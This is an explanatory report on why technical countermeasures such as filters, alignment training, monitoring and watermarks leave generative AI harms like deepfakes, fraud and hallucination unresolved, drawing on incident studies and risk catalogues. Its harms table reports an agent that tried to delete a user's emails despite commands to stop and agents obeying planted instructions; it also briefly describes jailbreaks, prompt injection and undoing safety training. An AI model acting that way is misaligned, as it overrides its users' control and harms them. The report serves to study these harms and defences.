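# Why technical countermeasures leave some generative AI harms unresolved

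## What are the harms, the defences and the risk that remains?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video after learning patterns from existing examples. A developer trains a model, the mathematical core of a system, on very large collections of examples, then adds parts such as a chat window, a search tool, and programs that check inputs and outputs. OpenAI's ChatGPT is a system that runs several GPT models. These systems are used so much that even rare failures add up. OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion images a week, according to a September 2026 report in The Next Web. If one in a million were harmful, that would be more than 3,000 harmful images a week.

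Some generative AI output harms people. Fraudsters imitate voices, users turn photographs of acquaintances into pornography, chatbots make up facts, and some people come to depend on a chatbot's company. Developers have tried to prevent or reduce these harms with defences, which are technical countermeasures built into or around an AI system or attached to its output, but the harms continue.

Harm here means a bad consequence for people, organisations, society or the environment. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. For example, a fraud that costs its victim $10,000 and affects one person in a thousand carries an expected harm of $10 per person. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the current defences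 in place. Some residual risk is normal, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can waste effort that would do more good elsewhere. How much risk remains and who bears it still need explaining. It often falls on third parties, meaning people harmed by an AI system they did not use.

### The path of one request

Suppose a user uploads a colleague's photograph to an image generator and asks for a sexual picture of her. The company can intervene at six points, two of them before the user types anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety document from September 2026, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which is about text models, together cover all six.

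1. Choice of training data: the developer removes harmful material, such as sexual content involving minors, so that the model learns less about producing it.
2. Alignment training: further training, after the model has learned from raw data, makes wanted answers likelier and unwanted ones rarer, so that the model tends to decline a request like this one.
3. Request filter: a program checks the user's words and the uploaded photograph, and blocks, changes or flags them before generation starts.
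4. Answer filter: a program examines the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the company's rules.
5. Account monitoring: the company looks for patterns across many requests, including misuse that shows only in aggregate, and warns or suspends the users responsible.
6. Watermark or provenance record: a hidden statistical pattern that a detector can find, or signed information attached to the file about how it was made and edited, accompanies any picture that gets through.

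The last item helps other people recognise the picture as synthetic but does nothing to prevent it, so it may not comfort the colleague much.

OpenAI tested its chain of defences with prompts written to draw out forbidden images. With the main model, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless picture, the defences blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. For sexual prompts, that final figure was 0.52%. These are good results, but they come from a fixed set of prompts with automated grading. OpenAI says the set does not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying 1.09% by 3 billion images would not give a reliable weekly total. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for a newer version, 2.6.

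A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its defences should prevent. In a prompt injection, the model reads a web page or document containing hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them, so the attacker need not be the user. Testers measure both by the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that obtain the forbidden result within a stated number of tries. The number of tries matters because a determined user will keep trying after a refusal. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with a hundred tries would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. Account monitoring is partly meant to stop such repeated attempts early.

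A company could reduce the rate of harmful outputs to zero by refusing everything, but this would cause over-blocking, which means refusing or filtering harmless requests. Every filter's settings balance over-blocking against letting harmful content through. Anthropic lists limiting enforcement on benign content among the main difficulties of running filters over trillions of words and word fragments.

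Much of the chain also works only if requests pass through the company's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, alter them and run the model elsewhere, without the company's request filter, answer filter or account monitoring. The choice of training data and the alignment training still affect the downloaded model, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that users can undo safety training by training the model further.

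### Who causes the harm and who suffers it

The colleague in the photograph is a victim of deliberate misuse, in which someone wants to cause harm and uses an AI system to do it. The victims are mostly third parties targeted with fraud, blackmail or sexual imagery. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), which studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, distinguishes two kinds of deliberate misuse. In some cases, the user applies a general tool to a purpose its developer forbids. In others, the developer shares the user's purpose, as with "nudify" apps, which exist to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The distinction matters for defences because the developer of such an app doesn't want to install filters that would block what it was made to do.

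System errors can cause harm without anyone intending it. A chatbot can invent a legal precedent or a drug interaction and present it as fact. The user who believes it is usually harmed first, although a client, a patient or a falsely accused person may be harmed more. Hoffmann separately counts cases in which a human was supposed to catch the mistake but did not. This distinction is useful because a more accurate model makes fewer errors without making the human checker more alert.

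Other harms build up slowly through ordinary use, even when no single answer would be considered forbidden. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. They also report that companion apps, which simulate a personal relationship, have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show patterns of growing loneliness and reduced social contact. The user is usually also the victim, and it is hard to say who caused the harm because the user chose the app and the company designed it to be pleasant to return to. Such effects rarely occur as separate incidents, as Hoffmann points out, so most are missing from incident databases.

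Building the system also causes harm before it has any users. *LLM Harms* (Chen, Atkinson and colleagues, 2025), a review of 200 studies of language models, includes among these harms the private data that models memorise from their training text, the energy and water that data centres consume, and the treatment of the workers who label data. It cites an estimate of more than 450,000 such workers worldwide, with median pay of $2.10 an hour. It also cites reports of symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress among those who label graphic or hateful text so that models can learn to refuse it. In this last case, building the defence itself causes harm and shifts part of the burden from users to workers.

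The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Hoffmann warns that intention is a matter of degree, with much negligence and recklessness between malice and accident, and that one case can involve several mechanisms. The division is still useful because a defence that works on one type may have no effect on another. In Hoffmann's example, security measures can reduce misuse while doing nothing about harm that comes from using a working system in the wrong setting.

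### How much harm remains

Two quantities decide how much a defence achieves. Coverage is the share of harmful uses that pass through a system where the defence is present. Efficacy is the share of those covered uses that the defence stops. Let H_i be the expected harm of type i without the defence, c_i the coverage and e_i the efficacy. The defence then prevents the fraction c_i × e_i, and what remains is

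H_i × (1 − c_i × e_i).

The total residual harm is the sum over all types. In an example with invented numbers, a filter stops 95% of the harmful requests it checks, and 60% of all harmful requests go to systems that have it. The table compares that starting point with two improvements.

| Situation | Coverage | Efficacy | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.95 | 43.0% |
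| Better filter | 0.60 | 0.99 | 40.6% |
| More systems use the filter | 0.90 | 0.95 | 14.5% |

Of the 43% that remains at the start, 40 points come from systems without the filter and only 3 from requests that slip past it, so even a perfect filter would leave 40%. An extra point of coverage removes more harm than an extra point of efficacy when efficacy is higher than coverage. For a weak defence that everyone already uses, an extra point of efficacy removes more. This comparison does not account for how difficult each improvement is, and retraining a company's own filter may be far easier than persuading a hostile website to adopt one.

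Vaccination researchers have long used this arithmetic. *The Case for Reactive Mass Oral Cholera Vaccinations* calculates prevented cases by multiplying reported cases by the vaccine's efficacy and the share of people vaccinated. The efficacy in that calculation falls from 85% in the first six months to 20% in the third year. Unless the developer keeps updating it, a filter can also lose efficacy as users learn its weak points, though on no fixed schedule.

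American air-pollution planners split the calculation further, into three terms. The National Emissions Collaborative's *Instructions for Providing Control Measure Information for State-Specific Rules* multiply what the control device removes by how well the regulatory programme achieves its planned reductions in practice and by the share of emissions that comes from facilities under the rule. Discussions of AI filters tend to leave out the second term. A laboratory test of a filter measures the device, but efficacy in the formula above has to mean how well the filter works in use, against people who choose their own words and try again.

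Even with a published test, efficacy can be calculated in more than one way. If every adversarial prompt in OpenAI's test counts as a harmful use, its system either blocked the prompt or produced a harmless picture about 99% of the time. If the count excludes prompts that produced a harmless picture anyway, the defences blocked about 95% of the rest. Both readings are fair, but the second implies more than four times as many misses per harmful use. Coverage is even harder to measure, because it requires counting harmful uses on systems whose operators may not keep or publish records.

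The formula also gives equal weight to all harmful uses of a type. If the most determined offenders do the most damage and are the most likely to get past a filter, a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests prevents less than 95% of the harm it covers.

A larger omission is displacement, since a user whom one system blocks may go to another that has no defence. After MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down, *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) compared it with three other sites. Each recorded more posts and contributors in one year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. MrDeepfakes had itself opened a week after the forum site Reddit banned its deepfakes section. Something similar happened after Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to imitate real people in May 2025. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025),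 the deepfake community organised to archive more than 5,000 of these models and re-upload them to Hugging Face, another host.

Neither case shows how much harm moved. Posts and uploaded models are only a rough measure of harm, and some of the growth on the three sites might have happened without any closure. If a fraction d of the blocked uses succeed elsewhere, the formula for the remaining harm becomes H_i × (1 − c_i × e_i × (1 − d)). With the invented starting values and d at one half, 71.5% of the harm remains instead of 43%. Wider coverage would probably also lower d, because blocked users would have fewer places to go.

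### Four explanations for the gap

Harm may remain because harmful requests get past the defences that are in place. If this were the main cause, much of the harm would come from well-defended systems, and better filters would noticeably reduce it.

In other cases, a defence exists but the system that did the damage lacks it. *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of image abuse with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, found that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were "far less visibly abused at scale". Abuse of Grok may be more visible partly because people share its pictures in public posts on X, while ChatGPT conversations are private. Still, the finding suggests that harm is concentrated in undefended tools, as we would expect if missing defences were the cause.

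A defence can also work as designed and still fail to detect some kinds of harm. A filter that judges one answer at a time has nothing to flag in a year of friendly conversations that leave a user more isolated. In the formula, its efficacy for that type of harm is close to zero, however high it is for others, and getting better at catching forbidden content will not raise it.

Finally, those with the power to act may have no reason to. Defences cost money, annoy legitimate users and slow releases, while much of the harm falls on people who are not customers. Bengio and colleagues describe competitive pressure to put speed before risk management, and find that developers' safeguards vary widely. Civitai's ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment processors, which suggests that the site could have acted earlier but lacked sufficient reason.

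This last explanation can lie behind any of the other three. When a tool has no filter, that explains the harm, but not whether the operator did not know how to build one, could not afford one, or preferred the traffic. An open-weight model on a private computer may have no operator, and incentives would then have to target the developer who releases the model or the site that hosts it.

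## Which harms persist, and how do we know?

Choosing between these explanations requires evidence about real cases. Most of the public evidence comes from news reports, which researchers and volunteers collect in databases. These reports leave little doubt that the harms continue, and they usually identify who was harmed, but they rarely include which defences the AI system had.

### A study of 499 incidents

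Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University classified 499 such cases by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025). They combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, the AIAAIC repository, and kept only the cases in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader.

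For each case, two of the researchers recorded the type of output, up to two groups who suffered, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. They started from earlier classifications of harms and failures and revised them as they read. After practising on a random tenth of the cases, they coded the rest separately and met to settle every disagreement. Where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case, so the counts mix confirmed and assumed harm. For example, when a chatbot convinced a user to put down a dog, they treated the decision as a mistake.

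The coders recorded 301 use-related failures, which arise from what a person did with the system. Malicious use accounts for 198 of these. The table lists the nine most common failures of all kinds. One case can have several failures.

| Failure | Cases | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 | 16% |
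| Hallucination (false claims presented as fact) | 56 | 11% |
| Output that ignores the norms of its setting | 36 | 7% |
| Poor training data | 25 | 5% |
| Improper use, such as unchecked professional work | 23 | 5% |
| Weakness to adversarial prompting | 19 | 4% |
| Failure of safety guardrails | 13 | 3% |

Most of the malicious cases involved deepfakes, which people used to impersonate executives, advertise scams, make pornography of real women and girls, or fabricate statements by politicians.

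Only the last two rows describe a broken defence, and together they cover at most 32 cases, or about 6%. Some of the 13 guardrail failures may not involve harmful content getting through, since that code also covers safety features that created a new problem. One might expect a larger number if harmful requests were mostly getting past the defences in place.

However, the 6% includes only cases in which a report mentioned such a failure, so the true share could be much higher. If someone reworded a request until a well-defended image generator produced a fake nude, the coders would record malicious use. They could add a broken defence only if the report described the rewording, and a journalist who has spoken to the victim may not know about it. Li and colleagues had no access to the systems' components or controls, and they warn that incident reports generally do not establish causes. They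 also suspect that guardrail failures are underreported, partly because companies have neither a duty nor a reason to publish them.

The evidence for missing defences is slightly better. Wherever a report identified the tool behind a fake nude, the tool used an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion. The researchers suspect that most of the worst applications also use open-weight models, but they often could not tell whether a case involved an open or closed model.

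The evidence about victims is clearer, because reports usually name or describe them. Most of the harm fell on third parties. The largest category, with 178 cases, consists mainly of impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. All but one of those cases harmed someone other than the user. Hallucinations were the most common source of harm to users and developers.

Li and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to study harms to third parties unless an outside body pays or forces them to, because a customer who receives a false answer can cancel a subscription, while the subject of a deepfake may have to sue. They add that tests of what a model can do mostly address harms to its users.

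In many cases, the harm also required more than one failure. When lawyers submitted nonexistent precedents to a court, the model had made them up and the lawyers had not checked them. Fixing either failure would have prevented the harm, so assigning such a case to a single cause would be misleading.

### What incident reports leave out

Both of the study's sources define an incident as a single event, which excludes most harms that develop slowly. Among the 499 cases, the coders found one each of addiction, over-reliance, job loss and excessive energy consumption. These counts are almost useless for estimating how common such harms are. Li and colleagues expect isolation, dependence and weakened critical thinking to fall largely on users, so a count that included them might show a smaller share of harm falling on third parties.

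Reporting bias distorts the remaining evidence. A deepfake of a celebrity is newsworthy, while an employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work has good reason to hide it. Bengio and colleagues note that embarrassment and fear of further harm also discourage affected people and institutions from reporting AI-enabled fraud and abuse.

The databases also omit requests that a defence blocked. A filter that blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests and one that blocked none could each produce a single incident, so nobody can calculate how effective a defence is from incident counts.

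Better classification cannot fill these gaps. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate every case in the AI Incident Database for severity, from negligible to catastrophic, in 13 categories of harm. The ratings help to distinguish a misread name at a graduation from a death, but MIT acknowledges that they reflect the biases of voluntary reporting and miss harms that develop slowly.

### How incidents with older kinds of AI differ

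Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents involving all kinds of AI into six mechanisms of harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

- **Harm by design:** the developer intends the harm, as with nudify apps.
- **Misuse:** only the user intends it. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities with the company ElevenLabs' voice software.
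- **Attacks on AI systems:** an attacker steals information from a system, corrupts its behaviour or disables it. Most of the recorded attacks are experiments, and those outside the laboratory are often jailbreaks.
- **AI failures:** a system makes errors, breaks down or produces biased results. The news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants.
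- **Failures of human oversight:** a person who should catch an error does not. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, yet human reviewers went on to invalidate more than half of those tests, and the UK government cancelled visas as a result.
- **Integration harm:** a system works as intended in a setting that does not suit it. Starbucks' scheduling software matched staff to expected customers but left employees with unpredictable hours and incomes.

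Hoffmann tested the scheme on a random sample of 200 incidents. AI failures played a part in 89 of them, more than any other mechanism, and most incidents were unintentional. But in Li's study of generative AI, malicious use was most common. The studies likely differ because Hoffmann's sample also includes facial recognition, driver assistance and scoring programs, which mostly do harm through errors, while image and voice generators can do harm when they work well.

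Li and colleagues draw a similar contrast with a study by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) of 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI. In that study, most harms were not malicious, and the great majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system. Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure and that most incidents harmed people who had not interacted with the system. They attribute both contrasts to differences between generative and traditional AI. Some of the gap may come from method, since Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their cases.

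The difference in malice is one of degree, since Li and colleagues recorded no malicious use in about 60% of their cases. The difference in victims depends partly on who counts as "interacting" with a system. Older systems also harmed people who were not their users in any ordinary sense, since defendants did not choose to use COMPAS and the test-takers did not choose the voice-recognition software. Still, Li and colleagues cite a separate study of speech generators that also found that most harms fell on people other than the user.

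In 48 of the 200 incidents in Hoffmann's sample (24%), it was unclear from the available information whether someone had misused a general tool or used one built to do harm. This matters for the four explanations because a user who misused a general tool may have got past a defence, while a tool built to do harm probably had none. For these incidents, we can't tell from the public record whether a defence failed or was missing. Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting that would include details of the AI system involved.

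### What the rising counts mean

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 until 2022. Growth has continued since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) recorded 101 incidents added from August to October 2025, and Atherton's next roundup listed 108 for the following three months. A later *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reported 148 added from May to July 2026. By 19 September, the database's numbering had reached 1697. The latest entries included reports of a man accused of making fake nudes of a former neighbour and an AI note-taker that added illegal drug use to an Australian patient's medical record.

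These increases do not measure growth in harm. Atherton, who works on the database, explains that clusters partly reflect what its editors chose to research. For example, after noticing faked media around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. Judging by their titles, 14 of the 25 political incidents in the May-to-July batch concern Kosovo. The batch also includes events from years earlier, such as a wrongful arrest in 2021. Stanford HAI adds that human review improves the records but delays their publication, and that coverage is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

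The OECD's automated monitor has a much broader scope. It averaged 326 incidents a month over six months and peaked at 435 in January 2026, around ten times the AI Incident Database's rate. By September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards. A hazard need not have hurt anyone. One recent entry describes AI agents that developed their own shorthand in a simulation. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they attract more attention. That could mean AI is causing less harm per use, or that journalists are writing more about AI.

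Neither database is enough to answer this question, because neither records how often people use the systems. If use doubled while the rate of harm fell by a third, the number of harmful events would still rise by a third.

Specialised trackers have the same limitation. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that collects reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. It grades each case by the strength of the evidence and rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 attacks since 2023. It found only one independent publisher for 201 of the 289.

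Companies' records may contain far more incidents than any of these collections. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a September report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and other companies had seen tens of thousands of security incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Most had no known real-world consequences. Atherton's May-to-July batch has 11 entries for agents and AI-assisted hacking combined. The two figures cover different things, but the gap suggests that little of what companies detect becomes public.

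### Evidence beyond incident databases

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread adoption. Their evidence varies widely across chapters. For sexual deepfakes, they cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had used AI to make fake or otherwise non-consensual intimate images of them. A survey can include people whose cases never made the news, though it misses victims who do not know the images exist.

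The available evidence on fraud, extortion and child sexual abuse material in schools includes many documented cases but no reliable measure of frequency. For manipulation, much of the evidence comes from experiments. In one, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after talking to an AI system, compared with 9 points after talking to another person. This shows that an AI system can persuade people, but it doesn't measure how often anyone uses one to deceive. As of late 2025, real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not widespread.

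Some risks in the same chapters mainly concern harm that could happen. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. That possibility is a good reason for caution, but it does not belong on a list of harms that persist.

An expert review can also omit persistent harms because its scope has narrowed. Bengio and colleagues deliberately concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and their 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Yet the collection and use of data was the second most common failure among Li's 499 cases.

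### Eight harms that continue

The table matches eight persistent harms with the defences meant to reduce them. "New records" are Atherton's groupings of incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. They show that cases are still being discovered, but should not be used to rank the harms. The explanations are judgements based on incomplete evidence, and several harms have more than one explanation.

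| Harm | Main defences | Evidence that it continues | Explanation that seems to fit | Is prevalence known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery without consent | Filtered training data, request and answer filters | 12 new records, and 2.2% of people in the ten-country survey | Defence absent; makers of nudify apps have no reason to add one | Partly, from surveys; not in schools |
| Fraud and impersonation | Request filters, account monitoring, watermarks | 27 new records | Defence absent, or companies have too little reason to apply it | No; many victims stay silent |
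| Political fakes | Answer filters, watermarks, provenance records | 25 new records, 14 of them about Kosovo | Defence absent in some tools; elsewhere, a filter cannot see how someone will present a picture | No; real-world influence is also poorly measured |
| Fabricated facts | Alignment training, links to sources | 19 new records, mostly of false citations and quotations; Stanford HAI reports hallucination rates of 22% to 94% for 26 models on one benchmark | Defence fails: it makes errors rarer without eliminating them | Only on tests, not in everyday use |
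| Emotional dependence and weaker critical thinking | Self-harm filters, referrals to expert help | Early studies cited by Bengio and colleagues; 11 new records link chatbots to delusion, self-harm, violence or unsuitable content for minors | Defence cannot see harm that builds up over many acceptable answers | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Alignment training, request filters, account monitoring | 177 attacks in 2026 up to 17 November, according to *AI Hacking Incidents* | Defence fails or is absent; 170 of the 289 reports since 2023 name no model | No; only published reports |
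| Agents that exceed their instructions or obey planted ones | Limits on permissions, filters against prompt injection | New records include an agent that tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop | Defence fails | No; companies hold most of the records |
| Use of personal data and creative work without permission | Removal of personal or protected material from training data | 86 of the 499 cases that Li and colleagues coded; developers still disclose little about training data, as Stanford HAI found | Developers benefit from the data and have little reason to hold back | No |

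## How is research on harms and countermeasures organised?

Researchers have catalogued AI risks and, separately, the measures that might reduce them. The catalogues are hard to combine, and the large public ones do not record which defences work against which harms, so matching the eight harms to their defences took judgement. The people who study a harm are also often not the people who could build a defence against it.

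### Catalogues of risks and mitigations

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered published classifications of AI risks, asked experts to suggest others, and copied each risk into a public database at MIT. By March 2025 it held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Each entry has a label for its cause: whether a person or an AI system brings the risk about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after the system's release. A separate label places it in one of seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains:

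- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Sexual deepfakes, for example, share a subdomain of malicious use with fraud and scams, while emotional dependence belongs under human-computer interaction.

About 26% of the entries concern the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, 7% human-computer interaction and 4% misinformation. These shares reflect what worries people who compile lists of risks. They do not measure how common the harms are, because several documents can list the same risk and a listed risk need not have harmed anyone. The documents also differ in which risks they include. On average, they covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered more than 19.

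In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) built the matching catalogue of remedies. They define a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, which is much broader than a technical defence and includes policies for whistleblowers and duties for company boards. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and researchers published between 2023 and 2025. They did this by hand after finding that language models sometimes invented, merged or left out entries. The catalogue has four domains and 23 subcategories.

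| Domain | Examples | Subcategories | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and oversight | Risk committees, whistleblower protection | 7 | 248 (30%) |
| Technical and security | Alignment training, filters, content labels | 4 | 101 (12%) |
| Operational process | Testing, data governance, monitoring after release | 6 | 295 (36%) |
| Transparency and accountability | Incident reports, access for outside researchers | 6 | 171 (21%) |

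Another 16 mitigations, such as "safety culture", did not fit any category. Alignment has only 9 entries, about 1% of the total, although it is one of the main defences in today's chatbots. The count can be this low because a single entry can cover a whole field of research, whereas "risk management" is split into 125 separate steps. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of entries does not show how important a mitigation is or how many companies have adopted it.

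Neither catalogue shows which mitigation works against which risk, partly because the frameworks do not all link the two. Saeri and colleagues classify seven of the 13 frameworks as explicitly connecting mitigations to risks, two as doing so by implication, and four as not doing so. They considered grouping mitigations by the risk they address, but a scheme based on the life cycle of an AI system and on whether a measure targets technology or people fitted more of the material. They describe mapping mitigations to risks as a critical next step.

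Even a complete map would show only what each mitigation is for. The catalogue contains no data on how effective mitigations are, what they cost, or how they affect one another. A table pairing the 24 risk subdomains with the 23 mitigation subcategories would have 552 cells, each needing its own evidence on coverage and efficacy. Inconsistent vocabulary makes that evidence harder to gather. "Red teaming" broadly means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, but frameworks differ on which methods it involves and who is responsible for it, so a test of one version may reveal little about another.

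### Risks and countermeasures for young people

In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) built a matrix of this kind covering people under 18. They searched eight publication venues in human-computer interaction, responsible AI and computer security, screened 735 records and kept 100 empirical studies from 2019 to 2026. The studies cover chatbots, image generators and older kinds of AI, such as programs that score families for child-protection agencies.

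The reviewers recorded the risks and countermeasures in each study, and whether each countermeasure had only been proposed, had been designed or built, or had been evaluated. They excluded countermeasures mentioned only as background. They then linked each countermeasure to the one or more risks it addressed. The table counts each item once, at the most advanced stage it reached.

| Most advanced stage | Countermeasures | Links to a risk | Risks |
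|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 24 | 40 | 11 |
| Designed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Built | 14 | 25 | 9 |
| Evaluated | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| No countermeasure | – | – | 5 |
| Total | 52 | 80 | 36 |

Half of the links are supported only by a proposal, and only 18% by any evaluation. The 13 evaluated countermeasures have just 14 evaluated links, which suggests that researchers rarely tested a countermeasure against more than one risk. The column for risks needs some caution because Saha and colleagues give a different count elsewhere. There they list 34 types of risk and name only one without a countermeasure, the reuse of children's data for purposes such as marketing. The gap between proposals and tests is wide under either count.

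Most evaluations measured technical performance, such as a detector's accuracy or whether users completed a task, and did not establish whether young people were safer. Detectors of sexual risk trained on conversations in which adults posed as minors, for example, did poorly on young people's real private messages on Instagram. Privacy lessons improved children's knowledge and self-reported habits, but the evaluations did not establish that the children came to less harm later. One writing tool gave step-by-step help instead of answers, but weaker students came to rely on it more because they had too little class time to work through the long feedback.

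For companion chatbots, researchers have proposed natural stopping points, limits on the characters' invented life stories, and encouragement to reconnect with other people. No evaluation lasted long enough to show whether any of these measures reduces dependence. No study tested a safeguard after users had had time to adapt to it, although the review describes children who reworded prompts to get past restrictions. Where a countermeasure has been evaluated, the results therefore show, at best, how well one component worked at the time of the test.

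Some countermeasures depend on work that few institutions can sustain. In one project, people had to check all 180 books that an AI system had generated for children. Social-service professionals warned that better detection could oblige their agencies to respond when they lacked the staff to do so.

Saha and colleagues sorted the countermeasures into MIT's categories and found none under model alignment or model security. The researchers who proposed them had taken the model as given and worked around it. Six kinds of countermeasure did not fit MIT's scheme, including designs that help users disengage from an AI companion, teaching that withdraws help as a learner improves, and consent between child and parent. Saha and colleagues attribute this to the scheme's focus on what an organisation can do to a model, its data and its governance, whereas these countermeasures concern relationships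 and development. They might also help with slow harms, but a company that used MIT's scheme as a checklist could miss them.

The review's main weakness is its narrow search. Of the 100 studies it included, 71 came from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Three security venues supplied 394 of the 735 records screened but only 3 of the studies, and most clinical, legal and industry research fell outside the search. One author did the screening and initial coding, and discussed difficult cases with a colleague. More importantly, a company may have released a parental control or an age check that no academic has studied, so some countermeasures that are only proposed in this literature may already be in use.

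The matrix shows that a defence can be "missing" because nobody has thought of it, because someone has described it but not built it, or because someone has built it but no developer has adopted it. More research would help in the first two cases, but much less in the third.

### The divide between AI safety and AI ethics

The gap between people who study children and people who train models is part of a wider split between AI ethics and AI safety research. AI ethics research has concentrated on injustice, discrimination, working conditions and people's ability to contest automated decisions. AI safety research has concentrated on how models behave, including how well they resist attack, how they work internally and what catastrophes more capable systems might cause.

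Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, measured how often the fields of AI ethics and AI safety engage with each other. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers drawn from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement with the other field's arguments and, separately, on integration of both fields' concerns in a single framework. The study classed papers that scored below 3 on both scales as disengaged.

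Of the 3,536 papers with full text available, 95.4% neither combined concerns from ethics and safety nor engaged much with the other field's positions. Of the remaining 163, 72 combined concerns without much engagement, 59 did both, and 32 challenged the other field without integrating its concerns. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be in this last group. Some ethics papers argued that attention to future catastrophes obscures the harm that present systems do.

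Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but low scores do not show that researchers refused. A paper about bias in credit scoring may have no reason to discuss jailbreaks. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did mention the other field, mostly in passing. The study also did not compare the two fields with other pairs of neighbouring fields, so the headline figure of 95.4% could be ordinary for specialised research.

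The scoring was also difficult. The authors scored 272 papers to check the model's scores. Agreement was initially modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the authors read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores, so the later figures do not come from independent judgements.

None of the 91 papers with a high engagement score addressed robustness and adversarial resilience, the area that includes defences against jailbreaks, compared with 20% of disengaged papers. As a result, researchers can easily fail to ask who suffers from a defence's mistakes. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic output can bias a model against marginalised groups. A safety test that counted only toxic answers would show an improvement, and the harm to those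 groups would appear only in a separate test for bias.

### Which harms researchers study

Other researchers have counted papers by the problem they address. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five large AI companies and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-stakes uses and risks after release, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. A paper with half its authors at a company counted as half a corporate paper.

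By this count, 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers addressed such problems. Only 6 corporate and 16 academic papers dealt with behavioural issues such as persuasion and flattery, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. Only four papers addressed moderation and filtering in practice. Companies rely heavily on filters, but outsiders have little published research from which to judge how well they work in use.

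The percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, not just those about safety. Safety and reliability papers of every kind made up only about 16% of corporate and 12% of academic output, so 4% is less negligible than it first appears. Dividing 4% by either figure would not give a share of safety research, however, because many of the matching papers were not about safety, including 74% of those on medicine. The search terms are also uneven. "Financial" could match a paper on predicting share prices, while the published list has no term for deepfakes. Companies may also study problems without publishing the work, which Strauss and colleagues suspect is becoming more common.

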